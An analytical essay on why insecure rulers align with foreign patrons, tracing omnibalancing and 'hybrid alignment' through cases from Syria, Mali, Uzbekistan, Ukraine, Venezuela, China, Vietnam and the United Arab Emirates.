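By the summer of 2015, four years into Syria's civil war, President Bashar al-Assad's army was short of men and losing ground. Russia began bombing his opponents that September, while Iran organised militias and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah supplied fighters. With their help he retook eastern Aleppo in December 2016 and later recovered most of the country's big cities.

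On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow. Russia was by then committed to its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Neither patron had formally abandoned him, but they could no longer send enough help in time to save him.

Most of the Syrian army hardly fought. Assad announced a 50% pay rise for soldiers on 4 December, too late to matter. Foreign airpower and militias had kept him in office for years but had not given him an army that would fight for him once they were gone. They had also made compromise look unnecessary. Talks with Turkey, which supported some of the rebels, had made no progress that summer, largely because Assad wanted Turkey to commit to withdrawing its troops from Syria.

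If Assad would have fallen in 2015 or 2016 without his patrons, they gave him eight or nine more years in power, and Moscow then gave him asylum. His eventual fall therefore doesn't show that they had failed him all along. Clients as endangered as Assad make patronage look ineffective in a simple comparison of rulers with and without patrons.

### Mali changes protectors

French troops arrived in Mali in January 2013 and stopped jihadist groups from advancing towards Bamako, the capital. Thousands were still in the region in August 2020, when Malian soldiers overthrew the elected president, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta. The French mission was to fight jihadists, and the troops' presence did not keep him in power. Colonel Assimi Goïta, one of the coup's leaders, took the presidency after a second coup in May 2021.

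France then temporarily suspended joint operations and pressed for a return to civilian rule, which would have meant Goïta giving up power. Fighters from Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, arrived in December 2021, and the last French troops left the following August. Omnibalancing explains the switch well, since Russia offered protection without asking for elections. But France had also failed to defeat the jihadists, was unpopular in Bamako and had announced troop cuts, so even a secure government might have looked for another partner.

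With Wagner's help, the army retook Kidal, a northern stronghold of Tuareg separatists, in November 2023, but the wider war went badly. JNIM, an affiliate of al-Qaeda, announced a fuel blockade of Bamako in 2025 and destroyed more than 100 tankers in the first months, according to allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026). In April 2026, JNIM and Tuareg separatists jointly attacked several cities, killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, and drove Goïta into hiding.

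According to Africa Confidential's *Moscow and Algiers agree that Goïta has got it wrong* (2026), Goïta reappeared with Russia's ambassador, and the Kremlin said it had thwarted a coup. Moscow has an obvious interest in saying so, and the attackers who did the damage were outsiders. According to the same report, Russian and Algerian officials had agreed a year earlier that the junta's demonisation of the northern militants would fail. If so, Russia was protecting a ruler from the results of a policy it thought mistaken, as one would expect from Boutton's argument.

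Russian forces have since become more entrenched in Mali. Africa Intelligence's *Moscow reinforces security footprint* (2026) reports that Africa Corps, the Russian force that took over from Wagner in 2025, was planning a station to jam drones and requesting new equipment for the army camp at Kayes, in the west. By October 2026 fuel was reaching Bamako only in convoys under Africa Corps escort, at very high cost. allAfrica, relaying an article by Hassane Sissoko, reports that Mali pays for this with mining concessions and gold-refining deals. The client is therefore paying the patron, although patrons are supposed to provide money that a ruler can spend on supporters.

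Russian protection has probably helped Goïta hold on to office, although the war has moved much closer to the capital. That protection has also become harder to replace. *Strengthening U.S. Security Assistance* (Gates Forum, 2025) summarises Jack Watling's argument that Russia keeps its partners by isolating them economically, capturing their elites and making their armies depend on Russian weapons. Goïta could send the French away because the Russians were ready to come, but he would now need to find someone else to guard the tankers before he could send the Russians away.

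## When do insecure rulers side with the strongest power, and when do they turn away from it?

Omnibalancing predicts that rulers will side with whoever protects them best, so they may join the strongest state or oppose it. Goïta chose Russia, which is weaker than the United States and its allies by almost any measure. The strongest state can usually offer more money, weapons and troops than anyone else, but it can also threaten a ruler at home by funding opponents, demanding fair elections or backing protesters. Any of these could remove the ruler from power without an invasion.

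The earlier numerical example can show how this affects the choice. Suppose the strongest power offers a defence treaty and a palace guard but insists on a fair election. The treaty and guard together would cut the domestic risk from 0.30 to 0.15 and the foreign risk from 0.05 to 0.01, so the ruler would have about a 0.84 chance of staying in power if he won the election. A weaker rival offers only the palace guard and asks for no election, which leaves the ruler's chance at 0.77, as before. On these invented figures, the ruler should turn the strongest power down if he has more than about a 9% chance of losing the election.

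If the rival collapses, the ruler's only alternative to the offer is having no patron, which gives him 0.67. He should now accept an election that he has up to a 21% chance of losing. If the strongest power can also cut off aid that pays the army, and losing it would raise the domestic risk to 0.45, the limit rises to about 38% because refusing would leave him worse off, even though the offer is no better.

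### Aid conditions after 1991

The Soviet collapse put many African rulers in roughly this position, and it changed the position of Western donors too. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that during the Cold War donors could not credibly threaten to withhold aid from governments that refused democratic reforms, because both sides knew that a government denied aid might turn to Moscow. Once rulers could no longer turn to the Soviet Union, donors could cut off uncooperative ones at little risk to themselves.

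Dunning tested this by reanalysing an earlier study, which had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. He found this small effect only in the years after the Cold War. This fits his argument, but comparing two periods cannot establish the cause. African governments had lost export income and access to private lenders during the 1980s, so they needed aid more. The fall of communist governments in Europe had also discredited one-party rule and encouraged protesters. Any of these changes could have made rulers give way.

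Similar donor pressure threatened some rulers less than others. Donors suspended new aid to Kenya in November 1991, and President Daniel arap Moi agreed within weeks to legalise opposition parties. He then won the elections of 1992 and 1997 against a divided opposition. Donors froze most aid to Malawi in 1992, and President Hastings Banda lost a referendum on one-party rule in 1993 and the presidency in 1994.

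Donors did not press all governments equally hard. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) found that, between 1973 and 2010, aid was on average associated with less democratic change only during the Cold War. But after the Cold War, undemocratic governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to block change. A ruler who has something the strongest power badly wants, such as an air base, can therefore get some of the leeway that rulers once got from the rivalry with Moscow.

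### Kuchma and the tapes

Rulers in the former Soviet republics still had Russia nearby as an alternative patron to the United States. Russia was much weaker, but it sold them gas, knew their armies and rarely questioned their elections. *Bringing the Leader Back In* (2005), by Miller and Arkady Toritsyn, again uses Ukraine and Uzbekistan as its cases, which Nakamura summarises.

The Ukrainian journalist Georgiy Gongadze disappeared in September 2000. In November an opposition politician released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma seemed to discuss getting rid of Gongadze. Protesters in Kyiv demanded that Kuchma resign, and Western governments pressed for an investigation. In January 2001 Ukraine and Russia agreed on a 52-point plan for military cooperation. After a meeting on 12 February, Kuchma also obtained Russian pledges to cooperate in high technology, industry and energy.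 The United States gave asylum to the former bodyguard who said he had made the recordings.

None of the Russian help was much use against a crowd. It probably mattered because it showed officials and businessmen who were considering deserting Kuchma that he still had a powerful friend. That is an inference, and the timing doesn't fully support it, because Kuchma had dismissed his pro-Western foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, in September 2000, before the recordings became public, and Ukraine already owed Russia a lot of money for gas. The scandal seems more likely to have hastened a turn to Russia than to have started it.

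Kuchma then became less interested in Russia as the danger at home receded, as omnibalancing predicts. The protests faded in the spring of 2001. In May 2002 Ukraine announced that it wanted to join NATO, and in 2003 it sent troops to Iraq. Russia had not become much stronger or weaker, so these changes are hard to explain with a theory based on power. However, the United States had by then accused Kuchma of approving the sale of a radar system to Iraq, and he may have sent the troops to placate a government that could still make trouble for him.

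### Karimov and the American base

Uzbekistan changed partners several times under Islam Karimov, so a change of ruler cannot explain the shifts. In 1992, with opposition parties active at home and a civil war starting in neighbouring Tajikistan, Karimov signed a collective security treaty with Russia and other former Soviet republics. He then banned the main opposition parties and drove their leaders abroad. In April 1999 he declined to renew the treaty. Miller's framework accounts for this broad pattern, since a ruler who has eliminated his opponents needs Moscow less.

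The events of 1999 fit the framework less well. In February, bombs exploded in Tashkent, the capital, in what the government called an attempt on Karimov's life. Two months later he left the treaty, although the framework implies that a newly frightened ruler should have moved closer to Russia. He signed a military agreement with Moscow that December, after fighters of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan had crossed into neighbouring Kyrgyzstan. So the framework correctly predicts the direction he moved if we allow him most of a year to respond.

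After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Karimov let American forces use the Karshi-Khanabad air base for the war in Afghanistan, where the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan was fighting alongside the Taliban. The American campaign destroyed much of the movement and reportedly killed its military commander. Washington also provided aid and prestige. In 2002 the two governments signed a declaration of strategic partnership in which Karimov promised democratic reforms, but he carried out few of them. For a time, siding with the strongest power in the world weakened his most dangerous armed opponents and required little of him in return.

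Between late 2003 and early 2005, crowds protesting against rigged elections forced out the presidents of Georgia and Kyrgyzstan and kept President Kuchma's preferred successor from taking office in Ukraine. Western governments and foundations had funded election monitors and civic groups in all three countries. Karimov forced the Open Society Institute, an American foundation, to close its Uzbek office in 2004. The fall of Kyrgyzstan's president, Askar Akayev, must have been especially worrying to Karimov, because Akayev had hosted an American air base just outside his capital and that had not kept him in power.

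American policy was also inconsistent. In July 2004 the State Department withheld up to $18 million in aid because of Uzbekistan's human rights record, but the Pentagon announced another $21 million the following month. The Pentagon's aid is consistent with the finding in *Aid Is Not Oil* that strategic importance protects a ruler, but the State Department's decision showed Karimov that part of the American government wanted him to change how he ruled.

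On 13 May 2005, soldiers in the Uzbek city of Andijan fired on a large crowd after gunmen had stormed a prison there. The government put the death toll at 187, while human rights groups estimated several hundred. The United States joined calls for an independent international inquiry, which Karimov refused. Russia accepted his account of an extremist plot, and China received him in Beijing less than two weeks after the killings. On 29 July, a flight carried 439 Uzbek refugees from Kyrgyzstan to Romania with American support. The same day, Uzbekistan gave American forces 180 days to leave. They left in November, within days of Karimov signing an alliance treaty with Vladimir Putin.

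Karimov's fear that the United States would help his opponents explains the date of the notice, and why he wanted a treaty with Russia at that moment, better than the other reasons for closing the base. The Taliban no longer governed Afghanistan, so he needed the Americans less, and Uzbek officials complained that Washington had not paid what it owed. These might explain a cooler relationship, but they don't explain the timing of the notice or his interest in the treaty.

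Miller finished the dissertation in December 2002, so the later break with Washington is a fairer test of its framework than the events it was built on. Internal threats were high and Uzbekistan's economic dependence on Russia was modest, so the framework predicted a moderately pro-Russian policy. The alliance treaty with Russia was in the predicted direction but went further. The larger problem is that internal threats had also been high in 2001, when Karimov turned to the United States. The framework does not include American behaviour, which changed most between his two decisions.

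### Venezuela after Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Vice-president Delcy Rodríguez took over. She first called Maduro the country's only president and said that Venezuela would never be a colony. Donald Trump warned that she would pay "a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro" if she did not cooperate (Fortune, 2026). She soon offered to work with the United States.

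Rodríguez's government released several prisoners on 8 January, and Trump said he had cancelled a second wave of attacks in response. He had already announced that Venezuela would deliver 30 to 50 million barrels of oil and that the United States would control the proceeds. By the end of the month, Rodríguez had signed a law that opened the oil industry to private and foreign companies.

We can explain these concessions without omnibalancing. They were bandwagoning by David's definition, because the United States was the primary threat to Rodríguez in January. She also had no other protector to choose. Russia and China had not prevented the seizure of Maduro, and 32 Cuban military and security personnel had died in the operation.

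The months that followed look more like a mixture of coercion and protection. In January the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he did not regard Delcy Rodríguez's government as legitimate, but in March the United States formally recognised her authority. In July it supported legal immunity for her, according to Pulzo's *Gobierno de Trump respaldó inmunidad para Delcy Rodríguez* (2026). Cortellessa reports in *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* that she speaks regularly with Trump and Rubio. American backing may discourage generals or members of Maduro's party from trying to replace her.

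The United States has also held off the election that would endanger Rodríguez most. The opposition leader María Corina Machado, whose movement appears to have won the 2024 presidential election, returned to Venezuela in October. Euronews' *EE.UU. descarta que Venezuela celebre elecciones por el momento* (2026) reports that Washington ruled out a vote for the time being that month, saying it would not be fair. Whatever Washington's motive, the delay keeps Rodríguez in office.

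But this protection is expected to end. RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026) describes an American plan under which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant in 2027. The Rio Times' *Rubio Eyes Venezuela Election in 2027* (2026) reports that in November Rubio said elections would "ideally" take place in 2027, but he gave no guarantee and named four reforms that had to come first. A ruler who could choose freely would hardly pick a patron that planned to replace her so soon. Rodríguez may be hoping that the plan is delayed.

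The search for American protection may have begun before the attack. Rodríguez's brother Jorge reportedly talked to American officials in 2025 about a transition that she would lead while Maduro went into exile. If he did, she may have seen Washington as a way to gain power as well as a danger. But the United States was already threatening Maduro's government by then, so coercion played some part in those talks too.

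A better test would be what Rodríguez does if the threat of another attack fades. If she moved away from Washington, coercion would explain most of the alignment; if she stayed close while rivals at home remained dangerous, protection would explain more of it. Her public speeches do not help much, because a leader who came to power through Maduro's movement has reason to sound defiant to its supporters whatever she has agreed with the Americans. Fox News' *Venezuela's Delcy Rodríguez snaps at Washington, declares 'enough' of US influence* reports that she told oil workers in January that she had had enough of Washington's orders. By June she was calling restored relations the right path, according to Europa Press' *Delcy Rodríguez ve la captura de Maduro como un "punto de inflexión"* (2026).

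### The missing coalition against the United States

Insecurity probably explains why some weak rulers, who needed Western money or feared Western pressure, did not try to join a coalition against the United States after 1991. It seems less able to explain why no coalition formed, because Kenya or Uzbekistan would have added very little to one. The states that could have led it were Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and perhaps India, and most of these were not weak clients.

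The leaders of Japan, Germany, France and Britain did not fear coups or rebellions, and their countries were already American allies. Walt would explain their alignment with the United States by American distance and intentions. Waltz would explain it by American military spending, which was more than a third of the world's total and which other countries had little hope of matching. Either explanation is more convincing for these four countries than regime insecurity.

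Russia in the 1990s is a better candidate. Boris Yeltsin used tanks against his own parliament in October 1993, and in 1996 he faced a communist challenger who led the early polls. The International Monetary Fund approved a loan of about $10 billion three months before the vote. Yeltsin objected to the expansion of NATO but did little to stop it, and a leader so dependent on Western money had good reason to limit the quarrel. But the Russian economy had shrunk drastically and the army was losing a war in Chechnya, so even a secure president might not have been able to do more.

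This problem affects any attempt to explain underbalancing by omnibalancing. A government that lacks the means to resist a dangerous power isn't underbalancing, so the analyst has to show that it could have done more and that fear of domestic enemies held it back. A fearful ruler may, for example, avoid arming people who might turn on him, or depend on the dangerous power for money. Gause's case of Iran's neighbours is stronger than the global one because those states had the means to do more and their rulers had specific reasons to distrust one another.

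### China's territorial compromises

There is detailed evidence that China's leaders made concessions abroad because of trouble at home, even though China was neither a client nor especially weak. *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, examined China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949. China had offered substantial compromises in 17 of them and usually accepted less than half of the contested land.

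Fravel extends David's argument from alliances to cooperation in general. A government in a territorial dispute can use force, offer a compromise, or maintain its claim and wait. Waiting is usually safest, because a concession makes the government look weak and a war might go badly. But a dispute keeps relations with the neighbour poor, which harms the government when it needs the neighbour's help. An insecure government may give up land so that the neighbour will close its border to rebels, increase trade or recognise the government's authority over a restless region.

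The timing in 1962 supports this. China was recovering from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation. That spring more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled from Xinjiang, in the north-west, to the Soviet Union, across a border that China guarded with 110 soldiers. China had refused border talks with Pakistan in 1959 and 1961 and with Mongolia in 1957 and 1960, but in 1962 it pressed Mongolia for talks and agreed to negotiate with Pakistan. It eventually conceded about 12,000 square kilometres to Mongolia.

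The same pattern recurred after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. In 1991, China settled its border with Laos and the eastern part of its border with the Soviet Union. As separatist violence grew in Xinjiang during the 1990s, it made concessions to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan and sought their help against the separatists. It received only about 22% of the land it disputed with Kazakhstan.

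China's willingness to compromise also depended on the type of dispute. It compromised at least once in each of its 16 land frontier disputes, in areas where minorities lived and neighbours could strengthen or weaken its control. It never offered to compromise over Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macao. Fravel explains that national unification was so important to the Communist Party's legitimacy that hardly any threat could have made a concession worthwhile. So even a very insecure government may refuse to give up something its claim to rule depends on.

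Insecurity did not always make China conciliatory. In October 1962, a few months after approaching Mongolia and Pakistan, it went to war with India. Fravel argues that India had refused unconditional talks and that China was trying to force it to negotiate. If he is right, domestic trouble alone can't predict cooperation, which also depends on how the other side responds. Moscow also helped bring about the Soviet settlement, since Gorbachev had accepted one of China's main demands in 1986, three years before Tiananmen.

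Fravel argues that China did not make its later concessions in order to balance against the United States. He points out that China's defence spending, training and military ties did not keep pace with the shift in power after 1991, and that several of the compromises began before the Soviet Union collapsed. The first point is evidence that China was not balancing very hard against the strongest power, but it does not show that domestic insecurity was the cause. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, wanted calm relations abroad so that he could restore stability and keep access to foreign markets and capital. But the Soviet collapse had removed the most serious threat on China's northern border, which would have given even a secure government less reason to arm.

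### What favours siding with the strongest power

Karimov's two decisions are the most informative comparison, because the ruler, the country and the nearest rival patron were the same in both.

| Ruler | Help against domestic enemies | Western pressure on the ruler | Alternative patron | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moi, 1991 | Aid | Legalise opposition parties | None of similar value | Accepted the conditions |
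| Kuchma, 2001 | Little | Investigate the Gongadze case | Russia | Moved towards Russia |
| Karimov, 2001 | War on Islamist militants | Weak demands for reform | Russia | Hosted an American base |
| Karimov, 2005 | Less than before | Allow an Andijan inquiry | Russia and China | Expelled the Americans |
| Rodríguez, 2026 | Recognition and a delayed election | Threat of force, later elections | None able to protect her | Cooperated |

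Karimov turned to the United States in 2001, even though Russia was available, while it was fighting his enemies and seemed willing to leave his government alone. He expelled it when it seemed likely to help his opponents. Moi and Rodríguez also faced American pressure, but neither had another patron who could make up for losing American goodwill. A rival patron therefore seems to matter most when the strongest power is a danger to the ruler. Five well-known cases cannot show how often this happens, and Rodríguez's case is a poor guide to what rulers choose when nobody is threatening to attack them.

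A ruler is also more likely to accept the strongest power's conditions if he expects to survive them. Moi could risk an election because his opposition was divided, but Karimov could not safely let foreigners investigate what his soldiers had done at Andijan. The strongest power is less willing to insist on its conditions when the ruler's country is strategically important, though Karimov still faced some criticism.

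The ruler must also believe that the strongest power will keep its side of the bargain once it has what it wants. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and the United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, American and other NATO aircraft attacked his forces and helped the rebels overthrow him. An insecure ruler most needs a promise of protection from his own people, and Gaddafi's improved relations with the United States had never included one.

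## Can a ruler get defence from one power and domestic security from another?

Gaddafi could have kept his improved relations with the United States and turned to another country for protection from his own people. Greitens and Kardon (2025) argue in *Security without Exclusivity* that a growing number of countries now do something similar, getting help from the United States against foreign attack and from China with policing and political control. They call this *hybrid alignment*, or security hybridization.

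The United States works mainly with foreign armed forces and coast guards, while China works mainly through its own internal security agencies, above all the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police. In *Does China’s Growing Security Outreach Matter*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative article for practitioners, Greitens and Kardon concede that this is a difference of emphasis. The Chinese military also cooperates with foreign armies, and the United States also trains foreign police.

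During the Cold War, they argue, Washington and Moscow each helped their clients with both defence and domestic security. Today each power is weak at what the other does best, so neither can easily insist that a partner deal with it alone. Ethiopia's case slightly supports the idea that patrons, more than clients, kept Soviet and American help separate, since Moscow showed little interest in the Derg's proposal to combine Soviet and American weapons.

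### What China offers

Xi Jinping launched the Global Security Initiative in 2022 as a framework for China's security cooperation abroad. According to *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Cameron Waltz, 2025), Chinese scholars often describe it as the international form of a doctrine Xi introduced in 2014. That doctrine treats "political security", chiefly the Communist Party's hold on power, as the foundation of national security. China can therefore offer other governments methods it developed to protect its own.

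Police training is the easiest part of China's offer to count. Greitens and colleagues found 863 training events for police and other internal security forces between 2000 and 2025, with participants from 138 countries. In a typical course, ten to thirty foreign officers attend several weeks of lectures at a Chinese police college. They may also study tai chi and often receive a copy of Xi's speeches. The annual number of events rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, then fell sharply in the pandemic. The publicly known total has not returned to its earlier level.

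The researchers included only events they could verify. More than 550 had not appeared in earlier research, and the rest came from other researchers' data. They left out conferences, most joint patrols, and courses run by companies such as Huawei. They confirmed 12,024 trainees and used average attendance to estimate a total of just over 20,000.

In September 2024 China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, said that China had trained 2,700 foreign officers in the past year. Greitens and colleagues could confirm about a third of them. Either China doesn't publicise many of its courses or it exaggerates the number of trainees. An instructor at Xinjiang Police College recommended in 2022 that trainees be bound to secrecy about course contents, so any unpublicised courses may well include some of the most sensitive ones.

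| Main subject | Training events | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| General police capacity | 246 | 103 |
| Crime, mostly drugs | 172 | 77 |
| Tactics, forensics and language | 132 | 77 |
| Counterterrorism | 77 | 47 |
| Guarding events and infrastructure | 65 | 32 |
| Immigration and borders | 57 | 59 |
| Public order and regime security | 53 | 32 |
| International police cooperation | 41 | 76 |

Only about 6% of the events fall under public order and regime security, compared with 20% under crime. The true share could be much higher, because the largest category consists of courses with vague titles like "law enforcement capacity building". In a few cases the purpose is clear. China trained hundreds of members of the Central African Republic's presidential guard in firearms, interrogation and the protection of leaders, and taught riot control to Cuba's Black Berets, a police unit known for suppressing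 dissent.

Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026), in *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, searched official announcements, published texts and news reports for agreements signed by the Ministry of Public Security. They found at least 205 since 2006, involving 74 countries, and 170 of the agreements were bilateral. They found 122 for 2008 to 2018, close to the total of 126 from the ministry's own annual figures, so their coverage of those years looks good. Chinese sources claimed more than 400 law enforcement agreements with 110 countries in 2023, but that figure may include agreements by other ministries and from earlier years.

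A police agreement with China is weak evidence that a ruler is looking for protection. Of the bilateral agreements, 69 mention transnational crime, 61 drugs and 57 terrorism. The mix of subjects has not clearly changed over time, which suggests that the Global Security Initiative was a new name for work already under way. The United States is among the five countries with the most agreements, and in 2006 its attorney general signed five memoranda with the Chinese ministry on subjects including terrorism, drugs and immigration.

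### Help against ordinary crime

Many governments have good reasons to want Chinese police training even if nobody is threatening to overthrow them. Forty of the courses dealt with cybercrime, telephone fraud and illegal gambling, which became a serious problem in Southeast Asia after criminal gangs moved there from China. Some Pacific island states have no army, so police training is the most important security help they can get. In Vanuatu, Chinese teams taught officers to use breathalysers donated by China. Greitens and Kardon accept that elected leaders with no wish to weaken democracy may want this help because they see no other way to make their citizens safer.

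The same police training can serve both crime-fighting and political control. In 2025 a Chinese police team spent 190 days in Solomon Islands and visited more than 70 communities, partly to deal with crime and partly to promote the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era model of neighbourhood policing and social control. An officer who has learned to trace a fraud gang through its phones can use the same method to trace the organisers of a protest.

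Greitens and colleagues describe the impact of training foreign officers as largely unknown. To find out whether training affects repression, researchers would need to compare police forces before and after training with similar forces that had none. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because governments already planning a crackdown might be the most eager to send their officers.

Showing that the training affects alignment would be just as hard. China's neighbours receive the most training, and they would deal closely with China anyway. The figure of 138 countries also includes Australia and several Western European states, most of which sent one or two officers to learn Chinese.

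Most of this help is also poorly suited to stopping a coup, because police trained in crowd control or drug investigation would have little to do with army officers. Training a presidential guard is better suited to that purpose, but it is a small part of what China is known to provide.

### Is it omnibalancing with two suppliers?

Greitens and Kardon hold that hybrid alignment is distinct from omnibalancing, both in theory and in practice. One difference is that the ruler in David's account of the Cold War had to appease his lesser enemies, whereas a ruler with two specialised patrons can resist foreign and domestic enemies together and may not have to concede much to either.

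In the opening example, the defence treaty gave the ruler a 0.69 chance of staying in power and the palace guard gave him 0.77. Suppose he can have both. The guard still halves the domestic risk to 0.15, and it doubles the foreign risk that remains under the treaty, from 0.01 to 0.02. His chance of staying in power rises to 0.85 × 0.98, or about 0.83.

However, nothing in David's argument limits a ruler to one patron. If two patrons can do more than one to keep him in power, he should take both. Hybrid alignment would then be omnibalancing with two patrons, and the change since the Cold War would be in what the great powers offer and on what terms.

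That is the more convincing reading when a ruler fears being overthrown, but it works less well for governments without that fear. According to *Playing Both Sides of the U.S.-Chinese Rivalry* (Greitens and Kardon, 2024), Hungary, a NATO member, agreed in February 2024 to cooperate with China on policing and counterterrorism. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had to worry about elections but hardly about a coup or a rebellion. Hybrid alignment describes which powers a government cooperates with, and omnibalancing is a claim about why. A government can cooperate with both powers for reasons that have little to do with fear.

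Greitens and Kardon do add something that David's theory lacked. Close ties to powerful democracies tend to encourage democratisation, so an authoritarian ruler who accepts American defence help may feel less safe at home and want more help from China. In the example, if the treaty brought in foreign influence that raised the domestic risk above about 0.22, even with the guard in place, the ruler would do better to keep the guard and refuse the treaty. Below that level he should take both, but he would still have reason to limit his contact with the democratic patron.

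### Vietnam between two suspects

Vietnam's Communist Party has reasons to distrust both China and the United States. China fought a border war with Vietnam in 1979 and disputes its claims in the South China Sea. The United States fought a much longer war against the party and would like Vietnam to be more democratic.

American help to Vietnam goes mainly to the Ministry of National Defence and the coast guard. The United States lifted its arms embargo in 2016, and the State Department granted Vietnam about $104 million in military financing from 2017 to 2023, according to ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore. When President Joe Biden visited Hanoi in September 2023, the two countries announced a "comprehensive strategic partnership", Vietnam's highest diplomatic rank. By November 2025 the United States had delivered three coast guard cutters and three of the twelve training aircraft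 Vietnam had ordered, according to Air Force Times' *US arms deal still up in the air after Hegseth visit* (2025).

The United States gives Vietnam modest defence support. It provides about $15 million a year in financing and has not promised to fight for Vietnam, and Hanoi's efforts to replace Russia as its main arms supplier seem to have stalled. In *Vietnam Wants U.S. Help at Sea and Chinese Help at Home*, Kardon (2025) warns Washington against overestimating its influence in Hanoi.

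Cooperation with China involves more senior Vietnamese officials. Tô Lâm, who became the party's leader in 2024, spent his career in Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security and led it. In December 2024, senior officials from the two countries' foreign, defence and public security ministries held their first joint "3+3" dialogue. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Xi and the Vietnamese leaders agreed during Xi's visit in April 2025 to raise the dialogue to ministerial level.

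The ministers met in Hanoi on 16 March 2026, where Wang Xiaohong called on the two public security ministries to do more against "colour revolutions", according to Asia News Network's *China and Vietnam’s 3+3′ dialogue demonstrates deep relations* (2026). These are mass protests that bring down a government, as in Georgia and Ukraine, and officials who use the term usually mean that foreigners are behind them. When Lâm visited China that April, the two governments agreed to share intelligence and experience on colour revolutions, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam, China issue joint statement on deepening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperative Partnership*. The two police ministers met again in Shenzhen on 17 November. Wang asked for a focus on political security and online fraud, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police chief meets Vietnamese counterpart* (2026), so the agenda covered both fear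 of protest and ordinary crime.

Vietnam has signed more bilateral agreements with China's Ministry of Public Security than any other country, but the count exaggerates how unusual Vietnam is. The ministry and its Vietnamese counterpart sign minutes at the end of their annual meeting on crime, and Zhuang and colleagues count each set as an agreement.

"The 2nd US Invasion Plan", an internal document that Vietnam's defence ministry completed in August 2024, less than a year after Biden's visit, gives some idea of what Vietnamese officials fear. The 88 Project, a human rights group, published an analysis of it in February 2026. The Star's *Pushing for trade, preparing for war* (2026) reports that the planners saw little current risk of war but believed Washington wanted to spread its values and gradually change Vietnam's system of government. The leaked documents treat China more as a regional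 rival than as a threat to that system.

Officials wrote this document for each other, which makes it better evidence than a speech, but they were military planners, whose job includes imagining attacks. Ben Swanton of The 88 Project argues that other internal documents show the same fear across several ministries. Nguyễn Khắc Giang, a political analyst, thinks it reflects the views of a conservative faction close to the army, and points out that Lâm has tried to strengthen ties with Washington. So the ministry that receives most of the American help also includes some of the officials who trust the United States least.

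If Vietnam's Communist Party fears a colour revolution more than it fears losing reefs, omnibalancing predicts that it will concede something to China or limit its ties with the United States. There are signs of both. ISEAS expects defence cooperation with Washington to grow slowly and stay in less sensitive areas. In a 2023 article, Kang disputes that Vietnam is balancing against China at all and describes its military response to risks from China as muted.

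But Kang explains this without appealing to leaders' fear of domestic rivals. In Kang's account, the Chinese and Vietnamese governments have dealt with each other for so long that they can settle disputes, and Vietnam's leaders do not think China threatens the country's existence. *Why Vietnam Is Swinging in China's Direction* (Nguyễn, 2026) attributes Vietnam's recent warmth towards China largely to erratic American tariffs and Chinese offers to build railways, including a $7.2 billion line from the border to the port of Hai Phong. Khang Vu, a political scientist interviewed on Sinica Podcast, denies that Vietnam is tilting towards China and regards non-alignment as the basis of its policy.

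Fear for the regime seems to explain well why Vietnam works with China against colour revolutions, but it is only one of several plausible reasons why Vietnam keeps its distance from the United States. The split between defence and domestic security partners is also less neat than the theory suggests, since the April 2026 statement provides for joint military exercises, officer training and naval visits with China.

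### The Emirates and the limits of tolerance

The United Arab Emirates is a better fit for the part of the argument about defence. American forces use Al Dhafra air base, near Abu Dhabi, and the two governments signed a new defence cooperation agreement in 2017. Washington named the Emirates a "major defense partner" in September 2024. Iran's strikes on the Gulf since February 2026 have made air defence more urgent than it was when Greitens and Kardon published their article.

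The Emirates is their other main case, and they describe its internal security cooperation with China as increasingly robust. In one publicly known example, Huawei agreed in a 2024 memorandum to provide technology and training to the police of Ras Al Khaimah, one of the seven emirates. The data on police training leave out purchases of this kind because the supplier is a company. The Emirates is also not among the 18 countries that, by Zhuang and colleagues' count, have signed bilateral agreements with China's Ministry of Public Security since April 2022. Much of the cooperation may run through companies, but these data cannot confirm that or show how much it matters to the rulers.

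The motive is also less clear than in Vietnam. Emirati rulers fear domestic opponents, and in 2013 a court convicted 69 people in a mass trial of Islamists. But about nine in ten residents are foreigners, whom the government can deport, and any police force would want good identification systems for such a population. The Emirates could be buying Chinese help to control dissidents, to catch smugglers and fraudsters, or because the price is good.

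The Emirati case shows that American tolerance has limits. In 2021 American officials concluded that China was building a military facility at Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi. The Emirates denied that it was military but stopped the work. In the same year, talks on selling the Emirates F-35 fighters stalled, partly because Washington wanted Huawei equipment out of the country's telephone networks. The rulers kept the equipment. Washington objects when Chinese help comes close to its own forces and technology, though it does not demand that its partners avoid China altogether.

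### Armies and police with different patrons

Hybrid alignment can leave a country with an army that depends on the United States and a police force that depends on China. Greitens and Kardon warn that this could set the two forces against each other and make a coup more likely where institutions are weak. A ruler who fears his American-trained officers might welcome the rivalry at first, because he could use Chinese-trained police as a counterweight without paying the full cost himself.

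However, the army may notice and act before the police become too strong. Powell's finding that counterweights raise the risk of civil conflict also applies here. Foreign patrons could make that conflict harder to stop, because each would have contacts in one force and a reason to want it to win.

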